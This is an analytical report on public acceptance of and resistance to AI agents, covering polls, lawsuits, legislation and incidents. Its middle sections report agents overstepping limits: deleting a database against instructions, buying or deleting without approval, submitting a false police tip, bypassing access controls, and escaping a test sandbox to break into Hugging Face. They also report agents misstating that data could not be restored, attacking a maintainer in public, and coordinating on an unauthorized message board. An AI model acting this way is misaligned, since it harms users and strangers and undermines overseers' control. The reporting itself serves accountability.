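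Researchers could partly establish a standard for how much news coverage robotaxi injuries should get by comparing coverage per injury for robotaxis and human drivers. Robotaxis almost certainly get far more. But the comparison wouldn't show how much coverage they deserve, because the cars in a fleet share software, so a fault that causes one injury may be present in every car.

Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) report in *The social amplification of risk framework* that critics also call the framework untestable and useful only for explaining events afterwards. They reply that they offered a framework for organising research, not a theory. This is a fair defence, but it means the framework can't be used to predict which accident will become a symbol. A report for Britain's safety regulator (HSE, 2001) adds that people combine media coverage with their own experience, so heavy coverage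 doesn't simply produce fear.

Publicity may be part of how the predictors work rather than a rival explanation. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that amplification strongly affected the social and economic damage but was systematically related to features of the risks and events themselves. If that applies to automation, publicity is partly how bystander risk or unfair judgement turns into opposition. A shocking story gives scattered people the same grievance, which a union or campaign group can then use.

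### Whether people simply accept what works

People sometimes accept machines because they are good and reject them because they are bad, but quality doesn't explain every case. Drivers left lane departure systems on much more often once most carmakers had replaced the beeping. Juma said that early fears in Africa about mobile phones and cancer waned as the benefits became more evident. Keedoozle, an automated grocery, deserved to fail because its machinery kept breaking down.

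But people have also accepted machines that worked badly. Early cash machines were fragile but popular, and owners of robot vacuums moved the furniture to suit them. The seat-belt interlock did what its designers intended but still provoked a backlash, and the Citibank dispute was not about how well the machines worked.

How reliably a machine does its task helps to predict whether people will keep using it, but is a poor guide to whether anyone will organise against it. Quality would explain nearly everything if we defined it more broadly, so that a self-checkout "works" only if the queue for a cashier is short and an honest mistake doesn't look like theft, but only because that definition includes most of the other predictors.

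A machine can also work well for one person and badly for another. Résumé-ranking software may save a recruiter a week of reading while wrongly rejecting applicants the recruiter never considers.

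## Resistance to AI agents so far

Like résumé-ranking software, an AI agent can help its user and still cause trouble for others. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser or an email account. The user gives it a goal. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. This sometimes continues for hundreds of steps.

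The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to make an error that matters. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 50-step task without an error only about 61 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). Real agents do better when they notice their mistakes, but when they miss one, the user may not be watching to catch it.

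In *Proactive Computing*, Lee (2026) distinguishes predicting what a user needs from deciding whether to act on the prediction. Most agents still wait for a user to set a goal, but they then have to decide whether to act each time they reach a form or payment page.

A bank owns its cash machines and a supermarket owns its checkouts, but an agent often works on someone else's websites and may deal with people who never asked for it. Robotaxis are the most similar of the earlier machines, because they make many decisions on public streets among people who didn't order them. But a robotaxi only drives, and pedestrians can see it coming, whereas someone who gets an email from an agent may think a person wrote it.

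### People who choose to use an agent

Programmers were among the first to use agents widely. In a mid-2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31 percent of developers said they used agents, and 38 percent had no plans to. OpenAI said in April 2026 that three million people a week were using Codex, its coding agent. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't separate out people whose employers expected them to use it.

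Figures for the general public mostly cover chatbots and other AI tools rather than agents. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the polling company's surveys, reports that 24 percent of Americans say they use AI tools "often", up from 17 percent in autumn 2025. Many of these frequent users have probably never let an agent spend money or send a message for them.

Some early users were alarmed when agents acted without their permission. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding company, when the agent deleted his live database despite instructions to change nothing. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him. In February 2026, Summer Yue,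 who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to wait for her approval. It lost track of the instruction to wait and began deleting her emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

These incidents led to apologies and repairs, but apparently not to any sizeable campaign against agents. This may be because an unhappy user can stop using an agent or give it fewer permissions. Owners of disappointing robot vacuums didn't organise either, possibly for the same reason. But an agent can cause much larger losses than a vacuum that chews a phone cable, and those losses don't always fall on the user. Lemkin's database held records about more than a thousand executives, who had no say in whether an agent could delete those records.

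### Customers who get an agent instead of a person

Customers don't choose the agent that answers a company's phone. More than half of the 1,001 American adults in one poll said they had tried to get around a chatbot (Tangermann, 2026, *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*). Asked to name their worst problem with customer service, 25.9 percent chose a bot that didn't understand them and 22.8 percent chose long waits. Only 13.6 percent trusted AI to handle a complex request.

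Parloa, which commissioned the poll, sells AI agents for customer service, so it benefits if companies think their current systems are driving customers away. It also benefits from the finding that 85 percent would be likely to accept a system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. That question assumes a success rate that customers cannot check before they call.

Gartner, a research and advisory company that doesn't sell chatbots, found similar results when it surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023. Sixty-four percent would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and the most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. The survey is now old, and AI systems have improved considerably since. In both polls, many people also said they might switch to a competitor, but there is some reason to doubt that they would, since First Chicago lost very few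 customers over its teller fee.

Some companies have started hiring people again after giving their work to AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality and said customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant and hired people to work alongside it.

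In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and managers were answering phones, and took the bank to the national workplace tribunal. Under pressure from the union, the bank apologised and reversed the cuts in August. As with self-checkout, the union had the motive and organisation to pursue the dispute, which most annoyed callers lack.

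Governments have also begun to guarantee access to a person. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 lets customers of large companies and essential services ask to speak to a person, and gives companies a year to comply. Since June 2026, European Union rules have let people who buy financial services online ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot or a similar tool. A 2025 US Senate bill on call centres would let callers transfer to a person in the United States.

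These rules resemble the terms that Citibank's customers won back in 1983. A right to speak to a person is of little use if the wait is very long, so Spain's law also requires companies to answer nearly all calls within three minutes.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

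Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees.

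The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning applies well to agents. If a company could blame its agent as a separate party, customers would have to seek compensation from software that has no money. The company can test the agent, limit what it may promise and keep records of what it said. Judge Mara Thorpe gave a similar reason for making Citibank pay for thefts it could have prevented.

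Later rulings have been less uniform, partly because they concern people who were not customers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that its answers could be wrong. In September 2025, a Hamburg court provisionally barred Elon Musk's company xAI from repeating a false claim about a campaign group. xAI's chatbot Grok had posted the claim, and the court treated the post as the company's own statement.

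Warnings may protect a company from some claims by strangers, although strangers are the least likely to have seen them. None of the three cases involved an agent that spent money or deleted data. Someone whose own agent buys the wrong thing may have a weaker claim than Moffatt, because the shop did nothing wrong and the user had authorised the agent to buy something.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

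Shops have a different complaint, that agents use their sites as customers. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, kept accessing the site after Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and put customers' accounts at risk.

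Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as the user it works for, and accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing shoppers ads. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. An agent that ignores sponsored products would threaten a profitable part of Amazon's business, and Perplexity needs access to large shops for its agent to be useful.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring the Comet agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month. If her reasoning prevails, large websites will be able to decide whose agents may enter, even when the user has consented.

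Amazon has been on the other side of this dispute too. Its "Buy for Me" feature uses AI to buy goods from other shops' websites for customers. In January 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and that some listings were wrong. The retailers could opt out, but only if they knew they had been included.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* resembles the dairies' fight against margarine more than a public backlash, since shoppers didn't start the case and some wanted the agent. The small retailers' complaint is more like the public's objections to other machines, because a company enrolled the retailers without their consent and left them to deal with the mistakes.

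### Agents that write to strangers

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent sent an effusive thank-you email to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The agent was part of AI Village, a public experiment run by a non-profit called Sage, which had told several agents to perform acts of kindness. Pike responded with a furious public post. Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

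In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used graphing program Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for new code. The agent looked up his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Its anonymous operator later denied ordering the attack, though outsiders can't easily check this.

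A rude email is easy to delete, and two incidents are too few to show how common such behaviour is. But neither man had used the agent or could have switched it off. A person who writes a hostile article has to spend an evening on it and may worry about being sued. With an agent, nobody has to spend that time, and an anonymous operator has much less reason to worry about a lawsuit.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

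On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police.

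*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and objected to a system "presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person". The police hadn't noticed what had happened, and might never have known if Anthropic hadn't told them.

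Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this kind of behaviour more generally. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

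Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't fully check this judgement because the company withheld the organisations' names and some details to protect their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations.

More serious incidents had come to light that summer. In July, OpenAI said its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained access to outside systems.

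Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which the company found in August among records its first search hadn't included. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In all four incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment had been set up incorrectly.

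A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute produced a far higher rate. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, about 21 percent, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. This rate can't be compared directly with one in 47,000, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and the model was attempting a hacking task without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Neither rate is much evidence of how an agent that books restaurants would behave.

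These incidents drew official complaints and calls for regulation, but no mass protest. Few people knew at the time that they had been affected, and only the developers had the full record. Applicants rejected by hiring software are in much the same position. Developers deserve some credit for disclosing incidents that nobody else had noticed, since disclosure exposes them to criticism that a more secretive rival would avoid. Anthropic gave notice nine days after discovery, which was slower than Waymo, which reported its collision with a child the same day, but more open than Cruise, which kept silent about the dragging.

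### What Americans say about AI in general

Public opinion of AI in the United States has become clearly negative. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Our World in Data, November 2026), Max Roser compared five surveys that had recruited people at random. Every one found more negative views than positive ones. The table shows four of them, along with an earlier Pew survey.

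| Survey | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | Whether AI will do more harm or good | 55% more harm | 34% more good |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% more harm | 9% more good |
| Pew | Published 17 June | AI's effect on society | 40% negative | 16% positive |
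| Pew | 22–28 June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

The wording makes a large difference. About half of Gallup's respondents took neither view, compared with only 11 percent of Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's figure for "more good" was 25 points higher than Gallup's, and its figure for "more harm" was 16 points higher. The surveys used different methods and took place at different times, but this suggests that many people in the middle lean towards optimism if they have to choose. The ratio of negative to positive answers is therefore an unreliable measure of how hostile the public is, though the surveys are much more reliable evidence of which answer is more common.

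Opinion has also worsened on questions that pollsters have repeated. In 2021, Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence computer programs in daily life makes you feel," and about twice as many people were more concerned than excited as were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, with slightly different wording, the ratio was more than five to one. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year.

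In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser reads this as 73 percent believing there is a risk, which is reasonable, but the poll didn't measure how likely they thought that risk was.

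None of these questions mentions agents. Someone who says AI does more harm than good might be thinking of fake videos, a child's homework or a local building site.

### Data centres, jobs and the companies

People also oppose data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Wilkins cites a Politico survey in which 41 percent of Americans would oppose a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28 percent in January 2026. Residents who object to a data centre's noise, water use or electricity demand would still have those objections if the agents it runs worked perfectly. Ipsos reports that in May only 27 percent of Americans agreed that AI data centres would contribute significantly to growth and jobs in their community. As with wind farms, neighbours may object more because they expect few of the benefits.

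People also worry about jobs. Ipsos reports that two-thirds of workers expect AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure on those who remain. Yet 44 percent of American adults say AI tools make them more productive at work. Both can be true because a tool that helps an employee finish sooner may also let the employer manage with fewer people.

Political differences also depend on the question. In the Pew survey that Roser cites, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. But 53 percent of Democrats and only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in a September poll, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A campaign about everyday annoyances might therefore attract broader support than one about AI's most serious risks.

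A poll measuring resistance to AI agents would have to ask about particular actions, such as whether people would accept an agent that booked their train, answered their complaint to an energy company, or wrote to them on behalf of a stranger. The answers would probably differ a good deal, since people judge machines differently as users, customers and bystanders.

### How use can rise while opinion worsens

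Use of AI has grown quickly while opinion of it has soured. Pew found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024 (Landymore, 2026, *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*). In the same survey, 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society. At least two-thirds of chatbot users therefore did not expect a positive effect, since that 16 percent would make up only a third of users even if all of them used chatbots.

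Adults aged 18 to 29 show the same pattern. They were the age group most likely to use chatbots, at 66 percent, and most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48 percent. They may have more to lose because many are looking for their first job.

People can use something and still wish it were less common. A student may use AI to write a cover letter because other applicants do, and still think everyone would be better off writing their own. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found this pattern in a 2023 study of American college students. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including them, to give it up. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with AI agents.

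Some people also have little choice about using AI. Employers tell staff to use it, and companies add it to software that people already have. Counting these people as willing adopters would repeat the mistake of counting installed seat belts as seat belts in use.

Wilkins suggests another explanation, that people like AI less as they learn more about it. In the Gallup survey, 70 percent called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up six points from 2024. But two trends in the same population don't show that the people who learned more are the ones who turned against it. Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. People in those countries might be more fearful for reasons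 unrelated to AI. Interviewing the same people before and after they started using an agent would be much more informative.

### Pushback in Britain

A King's College London report points to lack of choice as a source of resentment. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026), by the head of the college's Digital Futures Institute, describes the report's findings on British pushback against AI. Seventy percent of those surveyed thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. One respondent pointed out that people who stop using AI can still be exposed to it.

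Devlin argues that this powerlessness is feeding anger at large technology companies. Her article urges readers to push back. The 70 percent figure measures how avoidable people think AI is, not how many object to it, and some may find AI as hard to avoid as electricity and mind it just as little. Still, her explanation fits the Dutch smart meters, which very few people refused once they had the choice.

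The pushback Devlin lists consists of lawsuits over copyright, marches against data centres, and tens of thousands of letters to members of Parliament about private data. All of it concerns what AI companies take, such as creative work, water and personal information. AI agents could prompt similar complaints when they take up a stranger's time or fill in forms on someone else's website, but so far most of the people affected have had to object individually.

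## Which uses of AI agents are likely to draw scrutiny

The same AI model can book a holiday, answer a phone company's customers, check a tenant's references and write a bank's software. If public acceptance of agents depends on the same conditions as acceptance of earlier machines, people will respond to these uses very differently.

| Use | Who benefits | Who can opt out | Who bears errors first | Who is organised | Who can see the agent at work |
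|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant that books and buys | The user and the developer | The user, but not people the agent deals with | The user or a stranger | Large websites | The user, in part |
| Customer service agent with no human behind it | The company, and callers with simple requests | Hardly anyone | The caller | Some call centre staff | The caller |
| Screening of tenants or benefit claims | The landlord or agency | Hardly anyone | The applicant | Tenant groups and legal charities | The landlord or agency |
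| Office or research work inside a company | The employer | Few employees and no outsiders | The employer, then customers or the public | Some employees | The employer |

### A personal assistant that books and buys

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require large online platforms to admit users' agents on the same terms as the users themselves. Companies that provide agents would have to register with the FTC, keep records of what the agents do and avoid using customers' data for advertising. Users could also change agents freely, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). But the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent spends more than the user intended. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than they had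 in mind.

Existing law doesn't clearly settle who is liable for an agent's mistake. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects cash machine customers, but not from payments made by someone they gave their card to, and it is unclear how that exception applies to an agent with the user's card details. A European think tank, interface, suggests Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as a model, because it moves liability from the person in a self-driving car to the company behind the technology. The model fits agents imperfectly, because a passenger only names a destination, while an agent's user may have caused the mistake with a vague instruction.

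Users will probably not organise against an assistant that asks before it pays and whose provider refunds clear mistakes, since an annoyed user can switch it off. A large boycott or group lawsuit by users of such an assistant would count against this prediction. If providers refuse refunds, users could be in the same position as the British bank customers of 1992, whose individual losses were small but worth fighting over as a group.

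Strangers have more reason to object. In Australia, a user asked an agent to get them into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The US Congress banned a similar kind of queue-jumping in 2016, when it outlawed software that gets around limits on ticket purchases after fans complained that resellers' bots were taking all the seats. If agents begin to compete for doctors' appointments, people without agents may well demand a similar ban. This prediction would be wrong if agents took a large share of scarce bookings for several years and only the websites objected.

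One proposed remedy is to design agents to obey the law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors argue that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal actions even when these would help the user. The same design would protect people who lose a place in a fitness class.

Users can also lose money without noticing. The Regulatory Review explains that a developer can configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it, through instructions the user never sees. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals", because they direct an agent that is supposed to work for someone else. If the favoured retailers charged $2 more, ten million purchases would cost users an extra $20 million. Hardly anyone would complain about losing $2, so scrutiny would begin only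 when a journalist or regulator compared the prices.

### A customer service agent with no human behind it

Callers know whom to blame for a bad answer, because the agent speaks for the company they called. If the company has also removed its human staff, callers are in much the same position as Citibank's poorer customers in 1983. Complaints should therefore rise when a company stops letting callers speak to a person, even if the agent solves as many problems as before. A company could test this by removing the option for a random group of callers and comparing their complaint rate with that of the other callers.

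Many rules require only disclosure. The European Union can now fine companies that fail to disclose certain interactions with AI, Axios reports. Maine requires a company to tell consumers that a chatbot isn't human if they might otherwise be misled, and in Utah many businesses have to say so only when a consumer asks. With disclosure, a caller with a wrong bill knows she is talking to a machine, but she still isn't connected to someone who can correct the bill. Spain's right to speak to a person would help her more.

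California no longer allows the defence Air Canada tried, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

### Screening tenants and benefit claims

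In 2021, a security guard in Massachusetts named Mary Louis applied for a flat, with references showing she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. A screening company, SafeRent, had given her a low score. The building's managers turned her down and told her they didn't accept appeals. She became a lead plaintiff in a lawsuit alleging that the scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

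Besides calculating a score, an agent could search court records, question a previous landlord and write the refusal. It could also mistake an applicant for someone with the same name, and the applicant might never learn why the landlord refused.

People can organise quickly when they can see the mistake in an automated decision about their benefits. From 2015, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people it thought had been overpaid benefits. The system often spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned nothing for 13 fortnights while claiming benefits, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the other 13. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appeared to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier.

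A public campaign started within months of the system's expansion in 2016, but the government didn't abandon the method until 2019. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Each had received a demand for a specific sum, which they could check against their own records and compare with other people's.

An agent that demands money will therefore probably cause a backlash sooner than one that rejects applicants. Tenant screening may draw little attention until records come out in a lawsuit or inquiry, but the dispute could then be the most bitter of the four. This prediction would be wrong if landlords clearly told applicants about the agent and its mistakes, and applicants still rarely objected. Health insurance may follow the same course, since patients have already sued insurers for allegedly using AI to deny care their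 doctors had recommended.

California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect in January 2027, cover housing. A large business that lets software replace human judgement must generally allow people to opt out or appeal to a person. The rules don't cover government agencies, so they won't help someone whose benefit claim an AI agent has rejected.

### Agents at work inside a company

Office agents check invoices, write software and draft reports. The employer gets most of the benefit, and usually only the employer and its staff can see the work. Disputes over these agents are therefore likely to be about jobs, at least until an error affects an outsider who can trace it. This prediction would be wrong if an organised public campaign about the reliability of ordinary office agents began before any outsider had suffered a loss.

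The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test because it began with agents OpenAI was testing internally. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. More than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI reported five days later that its agents were responsible.

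Officials reacted quickly. Warner cited the incident when introducing the AI AGENT Act, and more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents. But the victim was a well-known company with the skill to detect an intrusion and a reason to announce it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own records, the public might never have heard about it.

Research agents that help develop the next AI models raise a further concern, because a mistake in their work could affect every product built on the new model. The Office of Congressman Whitesides describes a bill that would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work agents complete without human review.

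### Visible harm and the size of the risk

Scrutiny tends to follow when identifiable people are visibly harmed and it is clear who caused the harm. Harm without these features can be much larger in total. Suppose a booking assistant makes a million bookings a month and gets one in a thousand wrong, at an average cost of £200. A thousand people lose £200,000 between them each month, and each has a receipt to support a complaint. Now suppose an agent inside a pension company changes a line of software and underpays 500,000 pensioners by £2 a month. Few of them will notice, though together they lose £1 million a month, five times as much as the booking customers.

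The example is invented, and a company's internal controls might catch the error quickly. Employers also have a strong reason to check work that could cost them money, but less reason to look for mistakes that cost only their customers money, as the pension error does.

Public attention is sometimes warranted, as the Cruise crash showed. But the lack of a scandal is a poor reason to think a use of AI is safe, and companies that wait for complaints will mostly learn about errors that customers can see.

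### Who can look where the public can't

Incident reporting can reveal internal failures. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. The report argues that California still needs to ensure developers provide enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, though its recommendations would increase scrutiny of both companies.

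According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, state definitions of an incident depend largely on actual death, injury or loss of property. Aviation does better, because American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976. A similar system for AI could collect cases in which an agent almost deleted a hospital's records. Writing the definition may take time. Four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

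External audits are about to become more common. The White House's AI task force has told the developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is too early to know what the auditors will find or how much they will publish. New York's experience with hiring software suggests that an audit achieves little if a company can hide a bad result or keep using a tool that fails.

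Government testing has changed faster. In June, testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, was still voluntary, and a bipartisan draft bill gave no agency the power to block a release, IAPP reported. By December, Hashim and colleagues described the administration's approach as licensing in effect. A testing requirement still depends on having enough testers, and the Institute for Security and Technology criticised one proposed framework because it would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline.

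Insurers could also scrutinize agents, since an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to inspect the agent before selling a policy. But liability insurance pays only when someone makes a claim, so it does little about harm that victims can't trace. Insurance for a company's own losses doesn't have this weakness. Insurers also have little history to use in setting prices, and some would rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover.

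These arrangements do little to reveal errors by the pension company's agent. SB 53 covers the developer of the underlying model, and an evaluator who tests that model before release can't know which software a customer will later ask it to change.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that address these gaps.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main limitation |
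|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before an advanced model's release | A model used only inside a company might escape |
| FRONTIER Act | Set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
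| CLAIM Act (draft) | Make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | A victim must first know what happened |
| AI AGENT Act | Give users' agents access to platforms and make the agents loyal to users | Doesn't say who pays for an agent's mistakes |

None of these bills is law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards dealing with harm the public can't see, because evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Sara Jacobs, who sponsors the bill with another Democrat and a Republican, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*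 (2026)). A visible incident helped to produce a bill that would also cover incidents the public never sees, which is more hopeful than the gap between scrutiny and risk might suggest.

Other politicians rely more on lawsuits. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt US law covers agents that act against their instructions. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act as an attempt to clarify that law. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the gaps are most serious for the developers of the underlying models.

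A central dispute is whether a victim must prove that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its agent caused even if the developer had been careful. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose this under current law if they think AI is socially useful. Victims would then have to show that the company was negligent, which is difficult while nobody agrees on which precautions are reasonable. Anat Lior, another law professor, said that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. She was responding to the common worry that AI is too opaque for courts.

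But some mistakes have no equivalent of the red light. A pensioner who is £2 short can't sue until someone discovers the shortfall and traces it to an agent. Liability mostly adds to the pressure on companies whose victims already know what happened. Relying on it alone could discourage developers from investigating their own models, since whatever they found could become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and argues that government or neutral experts should check developers' work in advance.

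The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but recent incidents with agents have renewed calls for liability rules, including for harm during testing (Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). A separate product liability directive takes effect on 9 December 2026 and will make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective software. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, such as when an agent overpays for a hotel room.

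### Two readings of the lessons for companies

A company could learn from the earlier machines to let people choose a human instead, refund mistakes quickly and admit failures. The resulting trust may be deserved, because refunds give the company a reason to prevent errors, customers can show that something is wrong by leaving, and honest disclosure lets outsiders check the company's claims.

Refunds and easy opt-outs can also quiet people who ought to be asking questions. Suppose an agent overcharges 1,000 customers by $50 each, and only 5 percent notice and claim a refund. The company pays out $2,500 and has a reputation for generosity, while its customers are still $47,500 worse off. It has no financial reason to spend $20,000 on preventing the error. If it had to find and refund every affected customer, the error would cost it $50,000, and preventing it would save money. An easy opt-out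 can have a similar effect, because the customers most likely to campaign for a better agent are often the first to leave.

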